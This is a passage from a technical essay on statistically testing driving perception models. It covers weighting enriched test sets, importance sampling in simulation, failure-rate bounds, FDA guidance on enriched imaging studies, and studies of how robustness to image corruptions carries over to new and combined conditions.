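*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses this formula and the stratified estimate to correct for biased sampling in tests of models that work on computer code, but the formula doesn't depend on the kind of model. For example, a car fleet might have recorded a million pedestrians in normal use, 1,000 of them in fog. The team labels all 1,000, plus a random 10,000 of the other 999,000, and finds 100 misses in fog and 50 elsewhere. Each miss in fog counts once, and each other miss counts 99.9 times because the team labelled one in 99.9 of the pedestrians outside fog. The estimated failure rate is (100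 + 4,995) / 1,000,000, or 0.51 per cent, whereas the raw share of misses among the 11,000 labelled pedestrians is 1.36 per cent.

A team can enrich a test set heavily and still estimate the failure rate in use, as long as it draws the cases from recordings of normal use and notes each one's probability of being selected. Staged, simulated and generated images have no such probabilities, and neither do dashcam clips that people uploaded because something unusual happened.

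### What the slices and weights have to satisfy

The formula gives the right failure rate only if each $p_i$ is right, and a $p_i$ measured on a slice of hard images is often wrong. Suppose the 10 per cent miss rate for fog comes from a slice that is half light fog, in which the detector misses 2 per cent of pedestrians, and half thick fog, in which it misses 18 per cent. If nine tenths of real fog is light, the true miss rate in fog is only 3.6 per cent. Weighting the slice by how often fog occurs does not correct this error, which comes from the mix of light and thick fog within the slice.

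The remedy is either to sample the slice in the proportions found in use or to divide it further. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) proposes dividing the conditions until the failure rate is likely to be the same for all samples within a class, but admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically with realistic resources. Random sampling within each slice is less demanding, and it accounts for unnoticed differences, since these appear in their natural proportions. Unlisted conditions have no slice of their own, so failures under them enter the estimate only if they happen to occur in one of the random samples.

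The weights also have to use the same unit as the failure rate. If the rate is misses per pedestrian, the weight for fog is the share of the car's pedestrian encounters that happen in fog. A weather service can supply the share of hours with fog, but that figure could overstate the weight if fewer people walk in fog or the operator keeps its cars off the road then.

Finding weights for combinations of conditions is harder, because there are so many and nobody has counted how often each occurs. Wiesbrock suggests that engineers state how often each single value occurs and how the conditions depend on each other, for example that summer is warmer than winter. Software then calculates a frequency for every combination. Wiesbrock shows how to build such a model for automatic trains. People can read the assumptions and check them against field data, so they are easier to dispute than weights hidden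 in a dataset.

Wiesbrock argues that any approximation of the real mix is better than none. That seems too generous for a safety claim, because an engineer who underestimates how common fog is also underestimates the failure rate. It would be safer to calculate the failure rate with the lowest and the highest plausible weights and report both results. In the fog example, someone who knew only that fog affects between 0.1 and 1 per cent of pedestrians would report a failure rate of 0.51 to 0.595 per cent.

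Even a correct overall failure rate is an average, so it can hide a much higher rate in one group. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a railway system is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and one in 50 million with dark skin. If the two groups are equally large, the average is almost exactly at the limit, though the system misses people with dark skin 200 times as often. Wiesbrock concludes that the limit should apply to each group separately.

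Enrichment also makes the estimate of the total less precise. With $n_i$ independent examples in slice $i$, its standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{w_i^2\,p_i(1-p_i)}{n_i}}.$$

With 1,000 pedestrians in fog and 1,000 others, the standard error of the total miss rate is 0.22 percentage points, almost all of it from the 1,000 others. A simple random sample of 2,000 pedestrians from normal use would have a standard error of 0.16 points. The enriched set is much better for measuring the miss rate in fog but worse for measuring the total, so a team that wants both also needs a large number of ordinary cases.

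### A set that no weighting can repair

Some selection methods make any correction impossible. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, Hüger (2026) ran a small pedestrian detector on 1,000 frames from the Zenseact Open Dataset, a collection of driving recordings. Hüger used simple rules to tag frames for risks such as darkness, small pedestrians, crowds and people close to vehicles, then compared 200 random frames with the 200 with the highest risk scores.

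| | Random | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| Frames that reveal a miss in a risky condition | 34.0% | 98.5% |
| Pedestrians missed | 95.5% | 87.3% |

By the first measure the selected frames look far harder, but by the second the same detector does better on them. Much of the difference in the first row arises because a frame counts only if it has a risk tag. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 had none, so a random sample could average no more than about 37 per cent. The second row probably reflects how frames were tagged. The tags for small pedestrians, crowds and people near vehicles relied on the detector's own output, so a frame in which it had found nobody could not get those tags.

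Hüger warns that the first measure is not an unbiased measure of general performance and offers it as a way to find failures on a limited budget. The selection works for that purpose. But frames below the cut-off had no chance of being selected, so their $\pi_i$ is zero, and no weighting of the 200 selected frames can represent them.

### Importance sampling

In a simulator, a team can choose how often each situation occurs. Importance sampling uses this freedom to produce many failures and then corrects for having done so. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of situation $x$ in use and $q(x)$ its probability in the simulation, which statisticians call the proposal. With $F(x) = 1$ for a failure and 0 otherwise, the failure probability is

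$$\mu = \int F(x)\,p(x)\,dx = \int F(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} F(x_j)\,\frac{p(x_j)}{q(x_j)},$$

where the $N$ situations $x_j$ come from $q$. In the fog example, a test set that is half fog gives each miss in fog a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and each other miss a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The result is again 0.51 per cent. The stratified estimate is thus a simple case of importance sampling, with one weight per slice.

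The method is most useful for very rare failures. With plain random sampling, the relative error is roughly $1/\sqrt{N\mu}$, so measuring a probability of one in a million to within 1 per cent takes ten billion runs. A good proposal needs far fewer, but the method breaks down in three ways:

- The proposal leaves out situations in which the system fails. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) gives the requirement: every failure that is possible under $p$ must also be possible under $q$.
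- The proposal covers the failures, but in the wrong proportions. A few runs then get enormous weights and decide the result, a problem that *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) describes.
- The assumed $p$ is wrong. More runs then lead to a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) tried the method on camera-controlled braking. In a simulator, one car follows another at 70 km/h, 15 metres behind. When the car in front brakes, the car behind has to detect it and brake too. A run counts as a crash if the distance falls below two metres.

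The simulator's images were too unrealistic to test a detector, so the researchers replaced the detector with a statistical model of its errors. They had trained a YOLOv3 detector on KITTI's real road scenes and recorded which of 37,498 labelled obstacles it found. They then trained a small network to predict the probability of detection from the obstacle's type, position, rotation and degree of occlusion. In the simulation, the car detected the vehicle ahead with that probability in each frame.

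The researchers compared plain sampling with two proposals. The naive proposal set the chance of detection to 50 per cent in every frame. The adaptive one was trained over ten rounds of 100 runs to lower that chance mainly at the short distances where a miss causes a crash.

| Sampling | Runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | – |
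| Naive | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Naive | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The naive proposal produced the most crashes and by far the worst estimate. Nearly all its crashes involved misses at long range that would almost never occur with the real detector, and the estimate depended on the few least improbable runs. With ten times as many runs, the estimate rose by a factor of about 18,000, towards the adaptive estimate. With 100 runs, the naive estimate was too low by more than 30 orders of magnitude, yet its standard error was less than a fifth of its value. The adaptive estimate had a standard error of three quarters of its value, and two other ways of ranking near-crashes gave results between 2.0 and 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

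The estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ should not be read as the chance that a real car crashes in this situation, because the error model treats misses in successive frames as independent once it knows the obstacle's position and the other listed features. On that assumption, a detector that is right 99 per cent of the time misses 20 frames in a row with probability 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But a detector that misses a strangely shaped trailer in one frame will probably miss it in the next. If one vehicle in a million went undetected throughout the approach, the crash probability would be at least 10⁻⁶, about 200 million times the estimate. Innes and Ramamoorthy say that their method relies on a well-calibrated error model, and that the KITTI labels they used leave out influences such as weather, time of day and reflections from the road, which an enriched test set is meant to cover.

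In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) ran simulations with the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. They simulated a car cutting in front of the truck and added noise to the car's perceived position. In 2,000 untargeted runs, which took 26 hours, they found no collisions. Two targeted methods each found collisions within 300 runs.

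- Adaptive stress testing learns by trial and error which noise makes the truck crash, with a reward for more probable noise. It caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of the runs, but nearly always by the same pattern.
- Diffusion-based failure sampling repeatedly retrains a generative model on the noise that brought the truck closest to the other vehicle. It caused only nine collisions, which were more varied and much more probable. By the researchers' criterion, the truck could not have braked in time in four of them, and they attribute the other five to the planner.

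Neither percentage is a failure rate, and despite the paper's title Warner and colleagues don't calculate one. To do so they would have to weight each collision by $p/q$ and use a realistic $p$. If the proposal kept producing one pattern of failure, the sum would omit the other kinds. For $p$, they assumed normally distributed errors that grow with distance, as an upper bound that a safety specification might set, rather than measuring a real sensor's noise. These errors include perceiving a vehicle in slightly the wrong place, but not failing to detect it.

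*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees for a limited number of runs. Such guarantees address sampling error, but for a perception model the uncertainty about $p$ is usually larger, and only data from real use can reduce it.

### How many independent examples are enough?

Suppose a detector finds the pedestrian in all of $n$ independent fog scenes. Its miss rate need not be zero, because a detector with miss rate $p$ has a chance of $(1-p)^n$ of getting through without a miss. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

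$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation is good for $n$ above about 30. For 300 scenes the bound is 1.0 per cent.

| Independent scenes | Upper bound with no misses | Upper bound with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

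By the same calculation, 2,000 plain runs without a collision show only that the truck's collision probability is below 0.15 per cent per cut-in, for the assumed noise. Demonstrating that a component is very reliable takes far more data. A claim that a railway system detects 99.9999 per cent of people on the track would need about three million independent encounters without a miss. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) concludes that developers must quantify the uncertainty of such estimates, since data are nearly always limited.

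A test that allows no misses also rejects many good detectors. One with a true miss rate of 0.5 per cent has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 300 scenes without a miss. To show reliably that a detector stays below a limit $p_0$ when its true rate is $p$, a team needs more scenes. A formula that Wiesbrock gives can be simplified for equal risks of wrongly failing and wrongly passing the detector:

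$$n \ge \frac{z^2\left(\sqrt{p(1-p)} + \sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}\right)^2}{(p_0-p)^2}.$$

With risks of 5 per cent, $z$ is 1.645. For a limit of 1 per cent and a true rate of 0.5 per cent, the formula gives about 3,130 scenes.

All of this assumes that the scenes are independent. Scenes in driving recordings rarely are, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and, as Willers and colleagues note, recording teams often return to the same places. Suppose 300 fog frames come from ten drives of 30 frames each. If the detector either handles every frame in a drive or fails on every one, the team has only ten independent observations, and the upper bound rises from 1 per cent to 26 per cent.

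Most real data lie somewhere in between. Survey statisticians describe such clustering by a correlation $\rho$ between members of the same group. With $m$ frames per drive, the effective number of independent frames is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the 300 frames to the equivalent of about 77 independent ones, with an upper bound of 3.8 per cent. A team can estimate $\rho$ from how misses cluster in the data, but if the detector missed nobody, the test results contain no information about clustering. It is then safest to count drives instead of frames. That may still overstate the number of independent observations if all ten drives took place on the same road on the same foggy morning.

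Even in the best case, a slice of a few dozen images gives wide bounds on the miss rate. If a detector has no misses in 30 independent scenes, its true miss rate could still be one pedestrian in eleven. Such a slice will expose a gross weakness, since a detector that misses half the pedestrians would almost certainly miss at least one of the 30, but it can't show that a detector is highly reliable. Hüger's pool of 1,000 frames contained only two tagged as night, too few to give a meaningful miss rate. Hüger recommends reporting the result for such a small slice and stating that the evidence is weak.

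A small slice of the test set may still be enough to estimate the overall miss rate. If fog accounts for 0.1 per cent of pedestrians and ten drives show that the miss rate in fog is below 26 per cent, fog adds at most 0.026 percentage points to the total. But those ten drives are useless as evidence that the model meets a requirement for fog itself.

### Enriched studies in medical imaging

Most people who attend breast screening don't have cancer, so a random sample of a few hundred mammograms would contain very few tumours. Regulators have therefore had to decide what enriched studies can show. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), non-binding guidance from the US medical regulator that first appeared in 2012, covers software that marks suspicious places on images for a clinician to check. It describes three kinds of study:

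- a field test in actual clinical conditions, which may need an excessive number of patients if the disease is rare
- a study of existing images with extra diseased cases
- a "stress test", which also adds cases that are more challenging than usual but still within the device's intended use.

The FDA encourages stress tests because they give information about important subgroups and need fewer cases. It also says that these tests bias the results, and it advises against choosing cases by how the device performs on them. Adding small polyps to a study of software that looks for colon polyps of all sizes is an acceptable example. In driving research, the same advice would rule out test sets made of a model's own failures.

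The guidance permits some claims and limits others.

| Claim | Can an enriched study support it? |
|---|---|
| Clinicians do better with the device than without it on these cases | Yes, if both arms use the same kind of cases |
| The device helps as much in routine practice | Not directly; the benefit may look too large if the device helps most with difficult cases |
| A given share of positive results is correct in practice | Only with a disease frequency from outside the study |
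| The device works in a particular subgroup | Only with enough cases from that subgroup |
| The device works for everyone it is meant for | Only if no important subgroup is missing |

The last row concerns spectrum bias. In the FDA's definition, a sample has this bias when it lacks part of the range of people or cases in the target population. Adding difficult cases doesn't prevent it. A road test set with hundreds of scenes in thick fog still has spectrum bias if it has none in light fog.

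The guidance calls for a statistical adjustment, planned in advance, when claims are made about several subgroups, because each additional test is another chance of a false success. Road tests with many slices need the same adjustment. If a team tests 20 slices of 30 independent scenes each and wants to be 95 per cent sure that all 20 bounds hold, the simplest method raises the upper bound on the miss rate for a slice without misses from 9.5 to 18 per cent.

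The third row of the table matters for detectors too. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* reports the results of a device that flags X-rays with a suspected pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The FDA guidance doesn't cover triage devices like this one, but the arithmetic is the same. The test used 619 X-rays, of which 139 showed the condition. Sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the device flagged, was 94.2 per cent, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that it left alone, was 90.8 per cent. If a share $\pi$ of patients have the condition, the share of flags that are correct is

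$$PPV = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}.$$

In the test set this positive predictive value was about 75 per cent. In a hospital where 1 per cent of X-rays showed a collapsed lung, it would be about 9 per cent if the device's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. The precision of a pedestrian detector, the share of its reports that are correct, likewise depends on how often pedestrians appear. In a test set crowded with pedestrians, false alarms can be much rarer relative to correct detections than they would be on an empty motorway.

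This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the disease becomes rarer. Leeflang, Bossuyt and Irwig note in *Sensitivity and specificity do vary with disease prevalence* that several studies have found that they change. Willis (2012) found such changes among junior doctors who read X-rays, and thinks the doctors most plausibly adjusted their threshold for calling an image abnormal after seeing earlier results. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, radiologists judged the same 100 mammograms twice, once mixed secretly into routine work, where about 1 per cent of cases showed cancer, and once in a laboratory, where half did. They were more likely to miss a cancer when cancers were rare.

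The FDA calls this context bias. It shouldn't affect a perception model that stays fixed and handles each image separately, because the other images in the test set can't influence its output. In this respect, the stratified estimate is more reliable for such a model than for a radiologist. Context bias could affect a model that adapts to recent images, though. Testing it on hundreds of foggy scenes in a row might make it look better in fog than it would be when a car drives into a fog bank on a clear day.

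## Does robustness to known hard cases carry over to new ones?

A detector that performs well on every fog, rain and night scene in its test set will still encounter scenes on the road that differ from all of them. A scene can be new in three ways, and the evidence that robustness carries over is much stronger for some of these than for others.

| What is new | Example, for a detector tested in fog, in rain and at night | Does robustness carry over? |
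|---|---|---|
| Only the image | Another foggy road | Usually, if the fog, place and camera are similar to those already tested |
| The combination | Fog at night | Partly, and less with each condition added |
| The condition | Smoke from a burning field | Only as far as it resembles something in the training data, and sometimes not at all |

Most of the experiments use image classifiers, which name the main object in a photograph, rather than detectors. Many also test whether training a network on one condition improves its performance on another. But a safety argument requires that a good score on known conditions predict a good score on new ones. Comparisons of many models test this more directly.

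The ImageNet-C benchmark contains 15 kinds of image corruption. An early version of the paper that introduced it, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), argues that progress on the benchmark "should indicate general robustness gains" because the corruptions are numerous and varied.

### From one kind of noise to another

An experiment from the same year gave reason for doubt. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks to sort photographs into 16 categories, such as dog or car, so guessing would be right 6.25 per cent of the time. They trained each network on images with one kind of distortion, then tested it on new images with the same distortion and on images with other distortions.

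The networks beat human observers by a large margin on new images with the distortion they were trained on. This is good evidence that robustness carries over to new images of a known condition, although the same program distorted the training and test images, which makes them more alike than images taken in two real fogs would be.

Networks did much worse on distortions they had not been trained on. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise makes every pixel a little brighter or darker at random. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on either one did little better than guessing on the other.

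Training on more varied images did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two further networks on eight image types each, leaving out one of the two kinds of noise. Both networks were highly accurate on the image types they had trained on. They were right only 11 to 14 per cent of the time on the noise they had not seen, whereas a network trained on that noise scored above 70 per cent.

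A tester who had checked one of these networks on its eight image types, including one kind of noise, could reasonably have ticked "noise" on a list of conditions. But the other kind of noise was a new condition for the network, even though a person would see it as another example of the one already tested. The same could be true of "fog" or "night", so whether an image counts as a new condition depends on the model as well as on the words in the list.

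The experiment shows that a network can succeed on eight varied distortions and still fail on a ninth. But these networks were fairly small and trained from scratch on about a fifth of the ImageNet photographs, so the results are weak evidence of how badly a modern model would fail.

### Corruptions unlike those of ImageNet-C

Over the next few years, ImageNet-C scores rose a great deal, largely through data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Researchers deliberately left the test's own corruptions out of training. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) suspected that this was not enough, because an alteration used in training can still resemble one of the test's corruptions. For example, overlaying several shifted copies of a photograph produces something close to motion blur.

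One study built 30 new image corruptions and kept the ten that differed most from those in ImageNet-C, judging by how each changed a network's internal features. It set their strengths so that a standard network made about as many mistakes on the new set as on ImageNet-C. If the improvements on ImageNet-C had been general, the training methods that did better there would have kept their lead on the new set.

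| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on the new corruptions (%) | Share of the improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment (alterations chosen by a search program) | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% |
| AugMix (random mixtures of simple alterations) | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% |
| Stylized-ImageNet (photographs repainted in artistic styles) | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33% |
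| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |

The last column compares each method's improvement over standard training on the two sets. For Patch Gaussian, it is 1.1 points out of 8.8. The DeepAugment figure is rougher because that network had different training settings.

AugMix and Patch Gaussian were practically tied on ImageNet-C but more than four points apart on the new corruptions. A team choosing between them could not have learned from ImageNet-C which would handle new corruptions better.

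The share of the improvement that carries over also depends heavily on which new corruptions a tester picks. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error on a regular wave pattern, one of the ten, from 79.0 to 48.0 per cent, but on another, called "inverse sparkles", only from 76.7 to 74.3. Without two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have kept almost none of their improvement, with error rates of 57.3 and 57.2 per cent, against 57.4 for standard training.

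Mintun and colleagues also measured how closely training alterations resemble a corruption. Let $f(t)$ be the average change that a transformation $t$ causes in a network's internal features. The distance between a set of training alterations $A$ and a corruption $C$ is

$$d(A, C) = \min_{a \in A} \left\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}[f(c)] \right\rVert.$$

Researchers measured the distance from the typical effect of a corruption to the single most similar alteration in training. They trained networks with 512 different sets of alterations and tested them on the 15 standard corruptions. For 12 of the 15, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks that had trained on something similar usually made fewer mistakes. The measure is less reliable for some conditions that matter on the road, since brightness was one of the exceptions and, for fog, distance did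 not predict how well AutoAugment did.

The formula uses the minimum because a few similar examples are enough. When the researchers trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (stray extreme pixels), the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. This suggests why varied training can help with conditions nobody anticipated. More varied data are more likely to include examples that resemble the new condition, and even a few of them can help.

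Five classifiers whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation did better. Their error rates on the new corruptions ranged from 3.4 points lower than on ImageNet-C to 1.1 points higher. One of them, trained on about a billion Instagram pictures, had an error rate of 38.1 per cent on ImageNet-C and 39.2 per cent on the new corruptions. It therefore kept almost all of its advantage over the standard network, though it was also much larger.

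### From artificial to natural changes

Noise and blur added by a program are artificial, but a car also has to cope with changes that occur naturally. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) examined whether classifiers that are more robust to artificial changes are also more robust to natural ones. They evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 settings, including artificial corruptions and several sets of unaltered photographs collected in new ways.

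A generally better classifier does better on almost every test, so raw scores would have shown a link even if robustness to one change had nothing to do with robustness to another. To remove this effect, the researchers defined effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of classifier $f$ on the ordinary test, $\text{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the changed images, and $\beta$ the accuracy on the changed images that is typical of ordinary classifiers with the same $\text{acc}_1$. If classifiers with 80 per cent on the ordinary test typically get 68 per cent on the changed images, one that gets 71 per cent has an effective robustness of three points.

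The researchers compared effective robustness to artificial corruptions with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, the test set that Recht and colleagues collected. Among classifiers with special training or extra data, the correlation was only 0.24, so one accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. The researchers reached similar conclusions for other natural changes. The correlation reported earlier for segmentation networks, between artificial corruptions and real bad weather, was much higher at 0.759, but it was calculated from raw scores rather than effective robustness.

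The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but this helped only a little and not reliably. At best, it reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. One network trained on 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness.

Taori and colleagues give strong evidence against treating a corruption score as a measure of general robustness, but their results have limited relevance to driving. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs, and there is no obvious reason why training on noise or fog should help with them. They did not test whether robustness to artificial fog helps in real fog.

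In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) presented the best evidence of the period against the pessimistic reading. They built a test set, ImageNet-R, from 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. A standard network got 63.9 per cent of them wrong. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix, neither of which was designed for art, reduced this to 53.2 per cent. The error on ordinary photographs barely changed (from 7.9 to 8.0 per cent), so better general accuracy cannot explain the improvement. They also collected 1,000 real blurry photographs, and every method that helped on ImageNet-C helped on these too.

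In the same study, none of the methods helped with other natural changes. The researchers trained networks to recognise types of business from pictures of shopfronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada.

| Test images of shopfronts | Error of a standard network (%) | Error with AugMix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same countries, year and camera | 27.2 | 26.6 |
| Older camera | 28.6 | 28.0 |
| France | 56.7 | 55.4 |

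The error doubled in France, where shops look different. AugMix, the best of the four augmentation methods tested, reduced it by little more than one point. A manufacturer that takes a car to a new country could face the same problem even if the weather doesn't change.

The researchers also tested deleting random rectangles from the training images to imitate occlusion. On pictures of heavily occluded clothing, this raised average precision from 41.2 to 42.6 per cent. Repainting the training images in artistic styles, which does not imitate occlusion, raised it to 43.2 per cent. Both methods also improved scores on ordinary images, so neither seems to have taught the network much about occlusion in particular.

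Mintun and colleagues suggest that the findings conflict because robustness carries over to a natural change when that change resembles the artificial ones, and probably not otherwise. For example, artificial blur looks like real blur, but distorting a photo of an American bakery doesn't make it look like a French one. This explanation came after the results, but it fits both studies. Taori and colleagues themselves calculated a substantial effective robustness of 11.2 points for DeepAugment with AugMix on ImageNet-R.

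Resemblance is harder to judge for weather, where the name of a condition isn't enough to predict whether training on an artificial version will help with the real one. *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions in Object Detectors* (2023) describes a 2019 study in which training with artificial rain improved a detector's results in real rain. The study of artificial fog described earlier found no such benefit in real fog.

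### Do large pretrained models still fail on new conditions?

Large models trained on images from the web do much better under new conditions than the networks of 2018 did, but their robustness is still uneven. It is also harder to tell which conditions are new to them.

The web is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so the training data for these models included most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Good results on that test may therefore not carry over to new corruptions. Hendrycks and colleagues found the same problem with ImageNet-R, a test set of drawings, toys and other depictions of objects. Training on a billion Instagram pictures cut a network's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5 to 24.2 per cent, but Instagram has many pictures of drawings and toys. Training another network on a larger version of ImageNet, whose collectors had excluded drawings and paintings, cut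 its error only from 63.9 to 62.8 per cent.

For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore designed six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, another covers it with stickers, and a third redraws it in bent vertical lines. They tested 58 models on 16 categories of object. Recent models' scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off near the top, but the same models' scores fell much further on the new distortions and differed widely from each other.

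The researchers set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a typical model could only guess, so low scores were partly by design. To find out how much of the loss was avoidable, they trained one large model further on photographs with the same six distortions.

| Distortion | Correct before (%) | Correct after training on it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
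| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Glitches | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Brightness in a checkerboard pattern | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| None | 99.8 | 99.2 |

The model's average accuracy over the six distortions rose from 57 to 88 per cent. The images therefore contained enough information for most of the correct answers, but the model had failed to use it because the distortion was new. Part of the rise may come from tricks that work only for these six distortions, as the researchers suspect.

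The drop also varied greatly from one distortion to another. The model would have seemed to cope well with new conditions if tested only on the checkerboard, and badly if tested only on the stickers. The benchmark probably makes the models look worse than they are, because the researchers started with a larger pool of new distortions, found that current models handled the simpler ones well, and were less likely to include those that caused no trouble.

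Li and colleagues also tested 19 people. The best models matched or beat the best human observers on most of the distortions, although people still did better than every model on the strongest vertical lines. In 2018, people had been far ahead. The models improved on conditions that were probably absent from their training data, which weakens any claim that neural networks can't generalise beyond that data. However, their mistakes overlapped only slightly to moderately with those of people, so they are still not predictable.

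Newer studies also find uneven robustness, often to quite ordinary changes:

- Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday editing, such as JPEG compression and changes of brightness. They found the models generally not robust, and the changes also lowered accuracy in tasks that relied on the models' output. Having met a corruption on the web is evidently no guarantee of coping with it.
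- *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found that the weaknesses of vision-language models are specific to families of corruption, and that robustness does not simply follow from a larger number of parameters.
- *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested four recent detectors, three of them from the YOLO family, on everyday photographs with mixed corruptions. The average precision of all four fell steadily as the corruptions became stronger.
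- *COD10K-C* (2026) tested segmentation models that find camouflaged objects. The models kept about 97 per cent of their normal score in artificial fog. One of them, SINet-v2, lost 14 per cent of its score in rain, 23 per cent under noise and 25 per cent under motion blur.

The last result shows why performance in fog may not predict performance in bad visibility generally. Testing SINet-v2 only in fog would not have revealed its trouble with motion blur, which car cameras produce on rough roads at dusk.

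Training on more driving data does not necessarily help with rare events either. Manalu and colleagues tested 25 models on unusual dashcam clips. Seven had received extra training on driving datasets, and they had no clear or consistent advantage over the general-purpose models. The models differ in size and age, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the extra training. Still, a team cannot assume that a model trained specifically for driving will recognise an unusual event better than a general-purpose one.

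Pretraining on web images makes it harder to test whether a detector generalises to new conditions. The detector may do well on a condition that its developers never trained it on, either because it generalises or because the pretraining data contained thousands of examples. Only generalisation would be evidence about how it performs in other new conditions. To tell the two apart, a tester needs access to the pretraining data or has to invent conditions that the data is unlikely to contain.

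### When known conditions combine

Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of pedestrians on a clear day, 81 per cent in rain and 72 per cent at night. Rain costs it a tenth of its performance and darkness a fifth. If the two losses simply multiply, its score for rain at night should be

$$S_{\text{both}} = \frac{S_{\text{rain}} \times S_{\text{night}}}{S_{\text{clear}}} = \frac{81 \times 72}{90} \approx 65\%.$$

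A much lower score would mean that the conditions make each other worse, and tests of each one alone could not have revealed it.

In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) report the most systematic experiment on combinations. They used six distortions: lower contrast, blur, noise, inverted colours, a quarter turn and a swirl. They trained networks on clean images and on images with one distortion at a time, then tested them on 160 combinations of two to six distortions, counting different orders as different combinations. They repeated this for handwritten characters, small photographs of objects, and faces.

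The networks did almost as well on images with a single distortion as on clean images. If the losses from each distortion simply multiplied, the networks should also have done well on combinations. Accuracy on pairs was far above chance but clearly lower than on clean images, and it fell with every distortion added. With five or six distortions, it was rarely better than guessing.

Some of that decline was unavoidable, since blur and noise destroy information and six distortions can make a picture unrecognisable. But inverting the colours and rotating the picture can both be exactly undone, so they lose no information. The networks had learned to handle each distortion alone, yet with standard training they did not reach their clean-image accuracy on any pair. For pairs that lose no information, the failure comes from the combination itself.

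Mason and colleagues also tried to train the networks to produce similar internal features for the same picture under each individual distortion. This barely improved accuracy on combinations of distortions. Networks whose features were more similar under individual distortions generally didn't do better on combinations either. A network with a separate component for undoing each distortion did better in almost every case, but someone had to specify which distortions were present, and its results varied a lot between training runs.

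The experiment used mostly tiny pictures and quite unnatural distortions, so its scores don't transfer to road scenes. The early ImageNet-C paper reports that results on images of 32 by 32 pixels, the size of the experiment's object photographs, do not predict robustness on larger ones. But as in the experiment, a perception model for road scenes could score almost perfectly on separate conditions and still score poorly on their combinations.

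Schmidt and colleagues added artificial fog to Lost and Found, a dataset of small obstacles on the road, and tested how well two segmentation networks marked the obstacles as unknown objects. Neither network had trained on fog. In the table, "false alarms" is the percentage of normal pixels that a network wrongly marks when its threshold is low enough to catch 95 per cent of the obstacle pixels.

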